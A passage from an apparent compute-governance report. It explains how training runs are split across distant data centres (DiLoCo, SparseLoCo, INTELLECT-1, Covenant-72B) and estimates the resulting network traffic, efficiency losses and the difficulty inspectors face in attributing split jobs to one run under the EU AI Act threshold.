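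Less is public about OpenAI's GPT-4.5. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained the model on more than one cluster, but two clusters can stand on the same campus, so these may have been close together. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all carrying out plans to train across several campuses, but this was an analysts' account of plans rather than a record of finished runs.

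Since then, companies have mostly announced networks. Engineers call the connections within a rack or a tightly coupled group of chips "scale-up", those between racks in a data centre "scale-out", and fast connections between buildings, campuses or regions "scale-across". Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all working on scale-across networks, and gives power, cooling and space as the reasons. It also warns that two clusters joined by a fast link do not necessarily behave like one, because signals take time to travel and congestion or lost data can slow them further. Nvidia sells a scale-across network called Spectrum-XGS, which NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* recommends to developers whose training has outgrown one data centre.

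Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft published few details of the route. An Azure manager said that a network of sites would support "one complex job", but the company did not name a model trained across both. The Wisconsin site seems to have started operating later. The Russian trade press report *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* (ServerNews), on the site's launch, notes that Microsoft's chief executive was still speaking of the opening as a future event in late April 2026. Microsoft AI pre-trained the base model of MAI-Thinking-1 on about 8,000 chips in a single cluster.

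In Google's April 2026 announcements, Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that the company's new network, Virgo, can join 134,000 of its training chips in one data centre and more than a million across several. At 134,000 chips per data centre, a million would need at least eight data centres. Google's descriptions differ on which network carries the traffic between them. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) assigns connections between sites to an older network called Jupiter, while Google Cloud elsewhere describes Virgo itself as able to extend across several data centres. These descriptions may both be right if Virgo joins nearby buildings and Jupiter joins distant sites, but they don't settle this.

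| Case | What it establishes | Number of sites | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | finished model | "multiple" data centres | not published |
| Gemini 2.5 | finished model | "multiple" data centres | not published |
| GPT-4.5 | finished model | more than one cluster | not published |
| Microsoft Fairwater | working connection, no model named | two, with more planned | about 700 miles (1,100 km) |
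| Google's Virgo and Jupiter | stated capacity, no model named | several | not published |
| Nvidia test cited by Epoch AI | trial with a 340-billion-parameter model | two | 1,000 km |
| National laboratories | prototype | three | not stated, but the locations are public |

Google and OpenAI, which made the finished models in the table, have not published the dates when each data centre joined or left the run. Commercial secrecy probably explains much of this. Patel and colleagues observe that developers have almost stopped publishing their methods for keeping large runs going despite failures, because those methods are a competitive advantage. An inspector therefore cannot treat silence about a run's locations as a sign of guilt.

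### How far the ordinary reasons go

Developers that are open about using several data centres have little reason to do so as a way of avoiding a compute threshold. Google disclosed the practice before the AI Act became law, and Microsoft advertises it to customers. Honest developers spread their jobs across sites and over time for many reasons, so spreading them is very weak evidence that a developer is trying to evade a rule.

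Not every reason fits every run. By Epoch AI's figures, one pod of the kind that trained Gemini 2.5 could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days while drawing roughly 10 MW, so it could complete the example run in less than four months. A shortage of power at one site can explain why a developer splits a run thousands of times larger, but it is a poor explanation for splitting one that only just passes the European threshold. The developer of the smaller run might still have a good reason, such as small clusters it already owns, data it cannot move or a later decision to improve an old model. An inspector can ask the developer which reason applies and check the answer.

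Epoch AI considered spreading a training run over more than 1,000 very small data centres and saw little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them".

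## What the sites must send each other

Sites that train one model together have to send each other data to combine their work. The total depends on the size and number of these exchanges. In the example run, each site might send about 670 petabytes during training (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), or just one 400-gigabyte file.

These figures assume that three sites train the 200-billion-parameter model for 100 days. At 2 bytes per number, the weights take 400 GB, and so does each full update. A training step covers 16 million tokens across all the sites, so 20 trillion tokens take 1.25 million steps, or one every 6.9 seconds. Larger batches would reduce the traffic in proportion. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest used for DeepSeek-V3, the run would need about 317,000 steps and a quarter of the traffic. The figures leave out coordination messages, repeated transfers and backups.

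### An exchange at every step

In synchronous data parallelism, the replicas combine their work after every step, as Gemini Ultra's did across several data centres. The backward pass at each site produces a gradient, a list with one number for each weight. The sites average their gradients and every replica makes the same adjustment to its weights, so all three copies are identical again before the next step.

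A common way to compute the average is to arrange the sites in a ring. Suppose each site divides its 400 GB gradient into three parts of 133 GB. It sends one part to the next site, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After two such transfers, each site has the complete sum for one part. Two more transfers bring all three sums to every site. Each site has then sent four parts, or 533 GB. For R sites and an update of size S, the general formula is:

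data sent per site = 2 × (R − 1)/R × S

At 533 GB per step, 1.25 million steps come to about 670 petabytes per site. Spread evenly over 100 days, that is about 620 gigabits per second.

The sites can instead send their gradients to a central server, which returns the average. If the server is at one of the three sites, the sites send the same total as in a ring, 1,600 GB per step, but the server's site sends 800 GB and the other two send 400 GB each.

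Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for either method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with an exchange at every step would take about 5,000 years.

A developer can also split the model so that each site holds only some of its layers. Each site then sends its intermediate results for each token to the next site, which sends gradients back. If the result for one token is a list of 12,000 numbers, a plausible length for a model of this size, it takes 24 kilobytes. Over 20 trillion tokens, neighbouring sites would exchange 480 petabytes in each direction, which is on the same scale as the traffic in data parallelism. The company Pluralis Research has compressed such results by up to a hundredfold, according to Epoch AI.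 An inspector who examined one of these sites would find only part of a model.

### Training apart for many steps

The sites can cut the traffic by exchanging data less often. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure), each replica trains alone for a number of steps, then the sites average their weights. The number of steps between exchanges is the synchronisation interval, H. (The European Commission's formula uses the same letter for a chip's peak speed.) Local SGD is similar to the federated learning that the three national laboratories used for their prototype.

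*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, November 2023) adapted this idea to language models. Its standard interval was 500 steps, while most earlier work had used 20 or fewer. The method, Distributed Low-Communication training, has two levels of optimisation.

At the start of round t, every site has the same shared weights, θ(t−1). Site r trains alone for H inner steps on its own data, using a standard optimiser called AdamW, and ends with the weights θ_r(t). It then subtracts the new weights from the old:

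Δ_r(t) = θ(t−1) − θ_r(t)

The result is called a pseudo-gradient because the next stage uses it like a gradient, although it sums up H steps of training. The sites average their pseudo-gradients, with R again the number of sites:

Δ(t) = (1/R) × [Δ_1(t) + … + Δ_R(t)]

An outer update then produces the new shared weights. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, write it out as two equations:

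m(t) = β × m(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α × [Δ(t) + β × m(t)]

Here m is the momentum, a running total that carries forward the direction of earlier rounds. The factor β sets how much of the momentum is kept each round, and α sets the size of the update. In the original experiments, β was 0.9 and α was 0.7.

For example, a single weight might start the first round at 0.50 and, after the inner steps, be 0.47 at one site, 0.44 at another and still 0.50 at the third. The pseudo-gradients are then 0.03, 0.06 and 0, which average 0.03. Since there is no earlier momentum, m is also 0.03, and the weight falls by 0.7 × (0.03 + 0.9 × 0.03), or about 0.04. All three sites therefore start the next round with 0.46. Plain averaging would have given 0.47, so the outer update moves the weight slightly further in the same direction.

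With β = 0 and α = 1, these equations reduce to plain averaging. If the sites exchange after every step and use plain gradient descent for their inner steps, the method becomes ordinary data parallelism. If they average only once, after training ends, it becomes merging. There is no natural boundary between one run at three sites and three runs that a developer merges afterwards, because the two differ only in how often the sites combine their weights.

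A pseudo-gradient has one number for every weight, so it is as large as an ordinary gradient. The sites send less data only because they send it less often. With H = 100, the example run needs one exchange every 11.5 minutes, or 12,500 in total instead of 1.25 million, and each site sends about 6.7 petabytes over the run. With H = 500, each site would send about 1.3 petabytes. The sites do not exchange the internal state of their AdamW optimisers. Douillard and colleagues tried exchanging it and found that this tripled the data without improving the results much.

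The original experiment was small by current standards. Its main model had 150 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the example model. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, eight workers each continued for 64,000 steps on separate parts of a collection of web text, exchanging pseudo-gradients 128 times. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The final model's perplexity was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a model trained with the same compute but with gradients exchanged at every step.

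In the same experiment, the researchers sorted the text so that each worker trained on a different kind, and the final model was about as good as when they divided the text randomly. Jobs can therefore belong to one model even if their data have little in common. In another test, each worker had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, and perplexity was only 2.1% worse than with perfect communication. An irregular pattern of exchanges therefore doesn't rule out a single run.

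### Sending the update in pieces

With plain DiLoCo, each example site sends no updates for 11.5 minutes and then sends 533 GB at once. On a connection of 10 gigabits per second, that takes about seven minutes, during which the chips are idle. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the exchange out by dividing the model into fragments of three layers and sending each fragment at a different time. Each fragment is still sent once every H steps.

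If the example model has 108 layers, it has 36 such fragments, and each site sends about 15 GB every 19 seconds instead of 533 GB every 11.5 minutes. The total is still 6.7 petabytes, but the traffic is nearly continuous.

The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined version arrives, each site mixes it with its own weights for those layers, which have changed slightly in the meantime. Delays of up to ten steps barely affected model quality, but the researchers recommend no more than five because longer delays save little time. In the example run, five steps give the sites about 35 seconds to complete an exchange.

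Their remaining change was to send each number in 4 bits. In the example, using 4 bits instead of the standard 16 reduces the total to about 1.7 petabytes per site. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens, traffic fell from 4,418 terabytes to 11, a factor of 400. In their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, chips could spend 95% of their time computing with a connection of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with about 300 gigabits per second if the sites exchanged full gradients at every step.

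### Making the updates smaller

Storing each number in fewer bits is called quantisation. Developers can save more by leaving most of the numbers out, which is called sparsification. In SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues developed, each site sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later:

u = β × e_r(t−1) + Δ_r(t)

sent = Q(Top-k(u))

e_r(t) = u − sent

The site slightly reduces e_r, its store of unsent changes, then adds its new pseudo-gradient to it. Top-k selects the k largest values, and Q rounds them to a few bits. Whatever the site does not send goes back into the store, so a small change that recurs in many rounds eventually becomes large enough to send. The store also replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum.

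Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model of 72 billion parameters and report more than 146-fold compression in *Covenant-72B*. A site sends 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, for a total of 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. Compared with the 16-bit updates in the example run, the same scheme gives only 73-fold compression.

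The table shows Sarfi and colleagues' test results for eight replicas of a 512-million-parameter model. DeMo, a method from the company Nous Research, compresses updates heavily but still exchanges them at every step. The last column is the size of an update multiplied by the number of exchanges. Actual traffic also depends on how the network connects the replicas.

| Method | One update | Exchanges | Updates in total |
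|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients at every step | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 15, 8 bits | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

Suppose the example run combines H = 100 with hundredfold compression. An update then takes 4 GB, a ring exchange sends 5.3 GB per site, and the total is about 67 terabytes. Over 100 days, this averages about 62 megabits per second, close to the home upload speed that Epoch AI cites.

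That total is probably low for SparseLoCo, because different sites select different weights, which makes adding their updates in a ring less efficient. If every site sends its complete update to both of the others, the total is 100 terabytes, or about 140 with the 73-fold compression of Covenant-72B. That is still a fiftieth of what the sites would send with H = 100 and no compression.

### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

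The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in as many as eight data centres on three continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes 42 days of training on up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100 chips. Each machine trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes. The machines then averaged their pseudo-gradients in a ring, sending each number in 8 bits.

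The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when the ring also included machines in Asia. An update of this model takes about 10 GB at 8 bits per number, so each machine in a full ring sent nearly 19 GB per exchange. Step 74,700 came about 80% of the way through training, which implies roughly 930 exchanges in total. By that estimate, a machine that took part throughout sent about 14 to 17 terabytes.

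Even during the 38 minutes between exchanges, each machine sent a signal to a central store every two seconds, and the software removed any machine that failed to do so for six seconds. Another program kept measuring the connections and rearranged the ring to avoid slow ones, so a machine's neighbours could change during the run. All the traffic passed through one virtual private network, an encrypted network that only participants could join. A new machine first had to copy the current checkpoint from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes.

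Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates at a shorter interval of 30 steps. They trained for 20 minutes, then took about 70 seconds to exchange their updates. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with at most 20 in any one round.

The participants did not need to connect to each other directly. Each uploaded its update to its own storage space at Cloudflare, an internet services company. Software that checked the updates chose which to include, and all the participants downloaded those. An observer at one site would therefore see traffic to and from Cloudflare, but none to the other sites.

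Lidin and colleagues report a download limit of 500 megabits per second, but the limit may really be 500 megabytes per second. By the compression arithmetic above, each update was about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them at the reported limit would take about ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The higher limit fits much better. An estimate of the connection speed such training needs could be wrong by a factor of eight if it relies on the reported figure.

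### Handing over a checkpoint

Jobs that run in sequence need only pass on a checkpoint. The example model's weights take 0.4 terabytes, and the optimiser's state takes several times as much. The AdamW optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight. Douillard and colleagues count 4 bytes for each average and 4 for the weight itself, which comes to 2.4 terabytes for the example model. Including the 2-byte copy of the weights that the chips use for most calculations would bring the checkpoint to 2.8 terabytes.

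Three jobs in sequence need two such transfers, one after the first job and one after the second. At 10 gigabits per second, each transfer would take under 40 minutes, while the whole run lasts months. The receiving site also needs the training code and its part of the data, but it may already have them.

### Merging separately trained models

A developer that merges three models needs to bring their weights together only once. Each model's weights take up 0.4 terabytes, and the sites don't need to send the optimiser states because merging does not use them. If the merge takes place at one of the three sites, only the other two have to send their weights.

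Merging works best for models that started from the same checkpoint, so the sites usually also need to share one, which adds 0.4 terabytes for each site that receives it. If that checkpoint is a published model, each site can download it independently, and the sites don't have to send each other anything before the merge.

In Branch-Train-Merge, an early method, a developer copies one model, trains each copy on a different subject and combines the results. Douillard and colleagues describe it as roughly equivalent to DiLoCo with plain averaging and very rare exchanges. Branch-Train-MiX, which Meta researchers published in 2024, instead keeps part of each copy as a separate expert in a mixture-of-experts model and averages the remaining weights. A final round of training teaches the combined model which expert to use for each token. This adds a job after the merge, but it can run at one site,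 so the only traffic between sites is still one file per copy.

One model's training can combine several of these arrangements. After pre-training INTELLECT-1, its developers fine-tuned it in 16 separate runs, used eight more runs to fit it to human preferences, and made 16 merges among the resulting candidates. An inspector who looked only for regular exchanges would find the pre-training but could miss the later runs and merges.

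Merging the sites' models only once, at the end of training, produces a worse model than exchanging regularly, according to Douillard and colleagues, so a developer might accept the extra traffic of regular exchanges.

### What reaches the network

The table gives the totals for the example run under the assumptions above.

| Arrangement | Transfers | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 1.25 million exchanges | 670 PB per site |
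| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 12,500 exchanges | 6.7 PB per site |
| The same, with 4-bit updates | 12,500 exchanges | 1.7 PB per site |
| The same, with hundredfold compression | 12,500 exchanges | 67 TB per site |
| Jobs in sequence | one file per hand-off | 2.8 TB each time, or 0.4 TB for weights alone |
| Merging | one file per job | 0.4 TB per job |

Parallel jobs produce network traffic for as long as they train, in proportion to how often they synchronise. Compression makes each exchange smaller but does not reduce the number of exchanges. Kryś and colleagues conclude that infrequent exchanges make it much more feasible to split one run among several cloud companies.

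The volume of traffic is poor evidence by itself once the developer compresses the updates. At 4 bytes per token, the example run's training data take up 80 terabytes, so delivering a third of the data to each site means sending each one 27 terabytes. A developer might also train an unrelated model at one site and copy a 2.8-terabyte checkpoint to another site every day as a backup. Over 100 days, the backups would total 280 terabytes, which is more than each of three sites might send while training a single model together.

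Jobs in sequence and jobs that end in a merge may need only one file transfer each, perhaps months after the work began. That transfer need not cross a network, because a 2.8-terabyte file fits on an ordinary disk that someone can carry between sites. Carrying disks would be too slow for parallel jobs that exchange updates every 11.5 minutes.

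## What distributed training costs and how the cost affects attribution

Parallel training across distant sites can be inefficient in two ways. Chips may stand idle while updates travel between the sites. Each operation may also improve the model less, because replicas that train separately for many steps drift apart, and averaging their changes gives a poorer update than the sites would have computed together. Idle chips make a run longer and more expensive without adding to its FLOP total. Poorer updates increase the total if the developer wants a model as good as one trained at a single site, since the usual remedy is more training.

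Efficiency here means the compute one site would need to train a model of a given quality, divided by the compute a distributed run needs to reach the same quality. At 80% efficiency, the distributed run needs 25% more compute than a single site would.

Developers have already removed most of the idle time. INTELLECT-1's machines spent about 17% of each round exchanging updates when their ring reached as far as Asia. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates much more heavily and spent about 5.5%, and they didn't yet overlap the exchange with computation as Streaming DiLoCo does. The loss of quality is harder to measure and matters more for compute thresholds.

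### How the loss changes with size and number of replicas

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism, in which replicas exchange gradients at every step. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The DiLoCo runs used one, two, four or eight replicas, which synchronised every 30 steps. For each model size, both methods trained on the same number of tokens. The researchers searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each method, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences in results.

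The comparison used evaluation loss, the model's average error in predicting text it did not see in training. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model, but only 1.1% higher for the largest. With two replicas, the difference shrank from 0.7% to nothing as the models grew, and at 2.4 billion parameters DiLoCo's loss was very slightly lower.

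Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a 1.1% difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. In ordinary training, the model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.460, and the one with 2.4 billion reached 2.326 with 3.4 times as much compute. Eight replicas of the larger model reached 2.351. Interpolating between the two ordinary results suggests that a single site could have reached 2.351 with about 80% of the compute. The same calculation for a model with 180 million parameters gives 64%.

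Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo with one replica beat ordinary training at every model size. A single replica has no others to exchange updates with, so the improvement must come from the outer update, the extra momentum step that DiLoCo applies after each round. A developer with one large site could use this step too, so one-replica DiLoCo is a fairer baseline than ordinary training for measuring the efficiency lost by training across distant sites. The table gives the approximate efficiency of the 2.4-billion-parameter model relative to both baselines.

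| DiLoCo replicas | Evaluation loss | Efficiency against ordinary training | Efficiency against one-replica DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.323 | 103% | 95% |
| 4 | 2.332 | 95% | 87% |
| 8 | 2.351 | 80% | 73% |

Epoch AI reads the same experiments slightly more pessimistically. It estimates that going from one node to eight is like losing about a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 nodes would need six times the compute of a run at one site. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested it near that scale.

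The example run uses three sites, which falls between two and four replicas, where the measured loss is small. But the example model is much larger than any in these experiments. Charles and colleagues used their results to choose settings for runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo again did better than ordinary training, as they had predicted. The larger of those runs, however, took only about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/2,000 of the example run's compute, and used 20 tokens per parameter rather than 100. The trend towards smaller losses in larger models is encouraging for developers, but whether it continues to 200 billion parameters is still a guess.

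### Replicas that do not wait for each other

With ordinary DiLoCo, a site that fails or slows down can hold up all the others at the next exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence. Each group of chips that trains its own replica, called a learner, never waits for the others. After each step, it sends a central program, the syncer, a count of how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update.

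The syncer holds the shared weights and updates them in fragments. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, the quorum, to report. The quorum was one in most of the experiments. If the syncer has time to spare, it also waits through a short "grace window" so that more learners can contribute. It then collects the fragment from the learners that reported, combines their changes and sends the new version to all active learners, which overwrite their own copies. Learners that processed more tokens count for more. For example, with equal batch sizes, a learner that lost half the period to a fault counts half as much as the others.

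In one test, the researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters on two kinds of Google chip that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, they worked all the time, but the model's average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 without making the chips wait. Updates based only on the first learner to report therefore seem to produce a worse model than updates based on most of the learners.

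The main comparison used a 5-billion-parameter model, 1 trillion training tokens and eight learners. Without hardware failures, the decoupled model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on vision tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. The results were similarly close for models with up to 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models. These are Google's own measurements, and benchmark averages are less sensitive to small differences than evaluation loss is. In the figures from Charles and colleagues, 20% of the compute corresponded to a change in loss of about 1%, which such tests could easily miss because of random variation in their scores.

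The researchers then simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so that a chip failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even with software that dropped the failed machines and kept running. Training with eight decoupled learners did useful work 88% of the time, and the quality of the model barely changed. At that size, dividing a run into loosely connected parts could save a lot of time with little loss of quality.

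This advantage hardly applies to the example run. With 7,000 chips and the same failure rate, one would fail about every 75 minutes, so recoveries lasting tens of seconds would waste very little time. A developer would need another reason to split a run this size.

Decoupling also removes some patterns an inspector might expect among jobs that belong together. The sites can use different chips, work at different speeds and take part for only some of the time. In another experiment, the researchers began with four learners and at times added up to twelve more, to simulate spare chips becoming available at night. The run finished in 62% of the original time with no clear loss of quality. When it announced the method, Google DeepMind (2026) said it wanted to train models across more locations and varied hardware, so these uses are intended. But all the learners depend on the same syncer, and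 the software logs the order of events so that engineers can replay a run. An honest developer would therefore have a good record of which learners contributed and when.

### What Covenant-72B can show

Covenant-72B is a much larger trial of training with infrequent exchanges over ordinary internet connections. Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula 6ND. They compared it with two models of similar size that other developers trained in conventional clusters. The tests in the table cover exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge) and choosing a plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag).

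| Model | Training compute by 6ND | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B used the least compute of the three models and had the best MMLU score, but this does not show that distributed training was as efficient as training at one site. The models also differ in their training data, tokenisers and methods, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Better data could hide a substantial efficiency loss. Measuring the loss would require training the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same data at one site.

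The run also had difficulties that don't appear in the scores. Fewer participants than planned were available at one stage, so the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run. When improvement later stalled, they reduced the size of the outer update from 1 to 0.65, which helped. The system also kept slightly more participants active than it used in each round, so that replacements were always ready. Those left out of a round still used electricity and chip time but did not contribute to that round's update.

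Other models that developers trained over the internet did much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU in the same comparison, and Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would score. These results also don't isolate the effect of distance. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model of about the same date and training compute. Together, these runs show that a 72-billion-parameter model can be trained successfully this way, but not how much compute the method wastes.

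### Efficiency as a product of factors

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, combines results like these in a model of distributed training. Its central formula multiplies three factors, each of which is 1 if nothing is lost:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

Here η is the overall efficiency. The factor η_H accounts for the loss from synchronising rarely, η_comp for the loss from compressing the updates, and η_rep for the loss from averaging replicas that have diverged. Another factor applies only if sites hold different layers of one model and compress the intermediate results they send each other.

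The factor for the synchronisation interval is:

η_H = 1 − α × log10(H)

where H is the number of steps between exchanges. The coefficient α becomes smaller as the model grows and is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. If H is 50, its logarithm is about 1.70, so:

η_H = 1 − 0.05 × log10(50) ≈ 0.91

The developer loses about 9% of the benefit of its compute. If H is 1, the logarithm is zero and nothing is lost.

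Compression causes an even smaller loss. Rahman sets η_comp at 0.99 for updates compressed 150-fold, a figure based on Covenant-72B. Divergence usually causes the largest loss. In the cases Rahman models, η_rep is between 0.15 and 0.90, though many of these cases have far more replicas than the example run.

If the example run synchronises every 100 steps, η_H is 0.90. Compressing its updates adds a factor of 0.99. If η_rep is also 0.90, the overall efficiency is 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 80%. That is probably pessimistic for three sites, because Charles and colleagues' results imply that training with four replicas is about 95% as efficient as ordinary training, even for a far smaller model.

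Rahman fitted the main coefficients to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. The example run's three sites are within the tested range, but its model is 12.5 times the size of the largest one tested. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they act independently, which is doubtful, since replicas diverge partly because they synchronise rarely.

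Rahman treats Covenant-72B as confirmation because it matched LLaMA-2-70B's quality with fewer tokens. But the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak support for any particular efficiency figure, including the 0.99 for compression. Rahman acknowledges considerable uncertainty about exact values above 10^26 FLOP, but considers it a robust general finding that a determined developer could exceed existing compute thresholds using clusters each too small to require registration, at a higher cost than training at one site.

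### The trade between traffic and quality

The formula for η_H gives an estimate of what a developer loses by synchronising less often. The table applies it to the example run with α at 0.05 and no compression. The last column shows the compute needed to match training at one site, assuming the synchronisation interval causes the only loss. The traffic figures assume the original number of steps.

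| Steps between exchanges | Data sent per site | η_H | Compute for the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 670 PB | 1.00 | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 | 67 PB | 0.95 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50 | 13 PB | 0.91 | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 6.7 PB | 0.90 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 500 | 1.3 PB | 0.87 | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

By this estimate, synchronising every 50 steps instead of every step removes 98% of the traffic but requires about 9% more compute. Going from 50 steps to 500 removes 90% of the remaining traffic and requires another 6%. Compression then makes each exchange 150 times smaller, for about another 1%. A developer can therefore remove most of the data that an inspector might hope to see on the network, with little loss of quality.

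If the true losses are larger than modelled, a developer that wants a good model has to synchronise more often, and the jobs leave more evidence of their connection. Attribution is hardest if infrequent synchronisation causes only small losses. Experiments so far suggest that it does, at least for a few large replicas.

Merging is the extreme case of this trade-off, with a single exchange after training. Setting H to all 1.25 million steps of the example run gives 0.70, but no experiment supports using the formula for an H that large.

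### Why a less efficient run counts for more

Compute thresholds apply to the operations that a developer performs, whatever quality it gets from them. At 80% efficiency, matching the example run takes:

2.4 × 10^25 / 0.80 = 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP

All the compute used in training counts towards the European total, so two equally capable models can fall on different sides of the threshold. For example, a model trained at one site with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP is below the threshold, but reaching the same quality through distributed training at 80% efficiency takes about 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

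This makes splitting a run less useful for avoiding the rule. Without any loss of efficiency, the original run would use 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP at each of three sites. At 80% efficiency it would use 1.0 × 10^25 at each, so every job would reach the limit, and slightly lower efficiency would put them all over it. The developer could add another site or accept a weaker model, but more replicas usually mean a larger loss of efficiency. In an extreme case, if Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes were right, matching the example run would take 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above even the Californian limit.

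Idle time has no such effect, but an inspector who estimates compute from the number of chips and the length of the jobs will get too high a figure unless they allow for idle time.

An inspector also cannot tell from total compute alone that a run was distributed. A distributed run at 80% efficiency uses 25% more compute than the same run at one site. Differences in developers' data and methods change compute use by more than that, and the European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%.

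### When the loss deters splitting

A less efficient training run needs more chips or more time. At 80% efficiency, the example run needs about 8,750 H100s for 100 days instead of 7,000, or the same 7,000 for 125 days. Rahman's cost assumptions imply about $50,000 per H100, including its server and share of the cluster, so the extra 1,750 chips would cost about $88 million if the developer had to buy them. More purchases, longer rentals and more electricity also leave more records for an inspector to find.

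Waiting another 25 days is much cheaper than buying chips. Rahman uses an earlier Epoch AI model to estimate how long a training run can last before one started later, with newer chips, better methods and more money, would overtake it. At present rates of progress the limit is about four and a half months, so a 125-day run is just short enough. If an international agreement greatly slowed progress, Rahman estimates that the limit would rise to about two years. The agreement would then give developers both a stronger reason to hide training and more time to make up for the inefficiency of distributed training.

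Whether a loss of 20% deters a developer depends on what the developer would gain. Spending tens of millions of dollars to avoid the AI Act's extra duties would often make little sense, especially with the risk of a fine. One proposal that Rahman examines would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP. A developer determined to break such a ban might accept a much larger loss, because the alternative to splitting might be to have no model at all.

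The deterrent barely applies to jobs that run in sequence, because there is only ever one replica, so replicas can't diverge. In the example run, the two checkpoint transfers at 10 gigabits per second take up about 0.05% of the 100 days. Even if the chips were idle during the transfers, the FLOP total would stay at 2.4 × 10^25.

Running jobs in sequence can still take longer, since only one site works at a time. But a developer that could get 7,000 chips at each site for about a month could finish in roughly 100 days. It would not need a low-communication method, and the model need not be worse.

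### Does inefficiency solve the problem by itself?

If distributed training wasted enough compute, developers would avoid it and inspectors would seldom have to connect jobs at different sites. Epoch AI's analysis supports this reasoning for the largest models and the smallest participants. In December 2025, it found that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models. Compute for decentralised runs was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for leading models, so catching up would take about five and a half years even if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that decentralised projects could obtain enough chips to catch up this decade. It also expected leading companies to avoid training over the public internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres.

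But the European threshold is far below the largest runs. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That would be about twice the threshold, even if the network used the compute inefficiently.

The argument also applies poorly to training split across a few large data centres. In the Google experiments, the performance penalty almost disappeared with two replicas, and it shrank as models grew. The largest runs, which regulators have most reason to watch, may therefore lose the least performance when split into a few parts.

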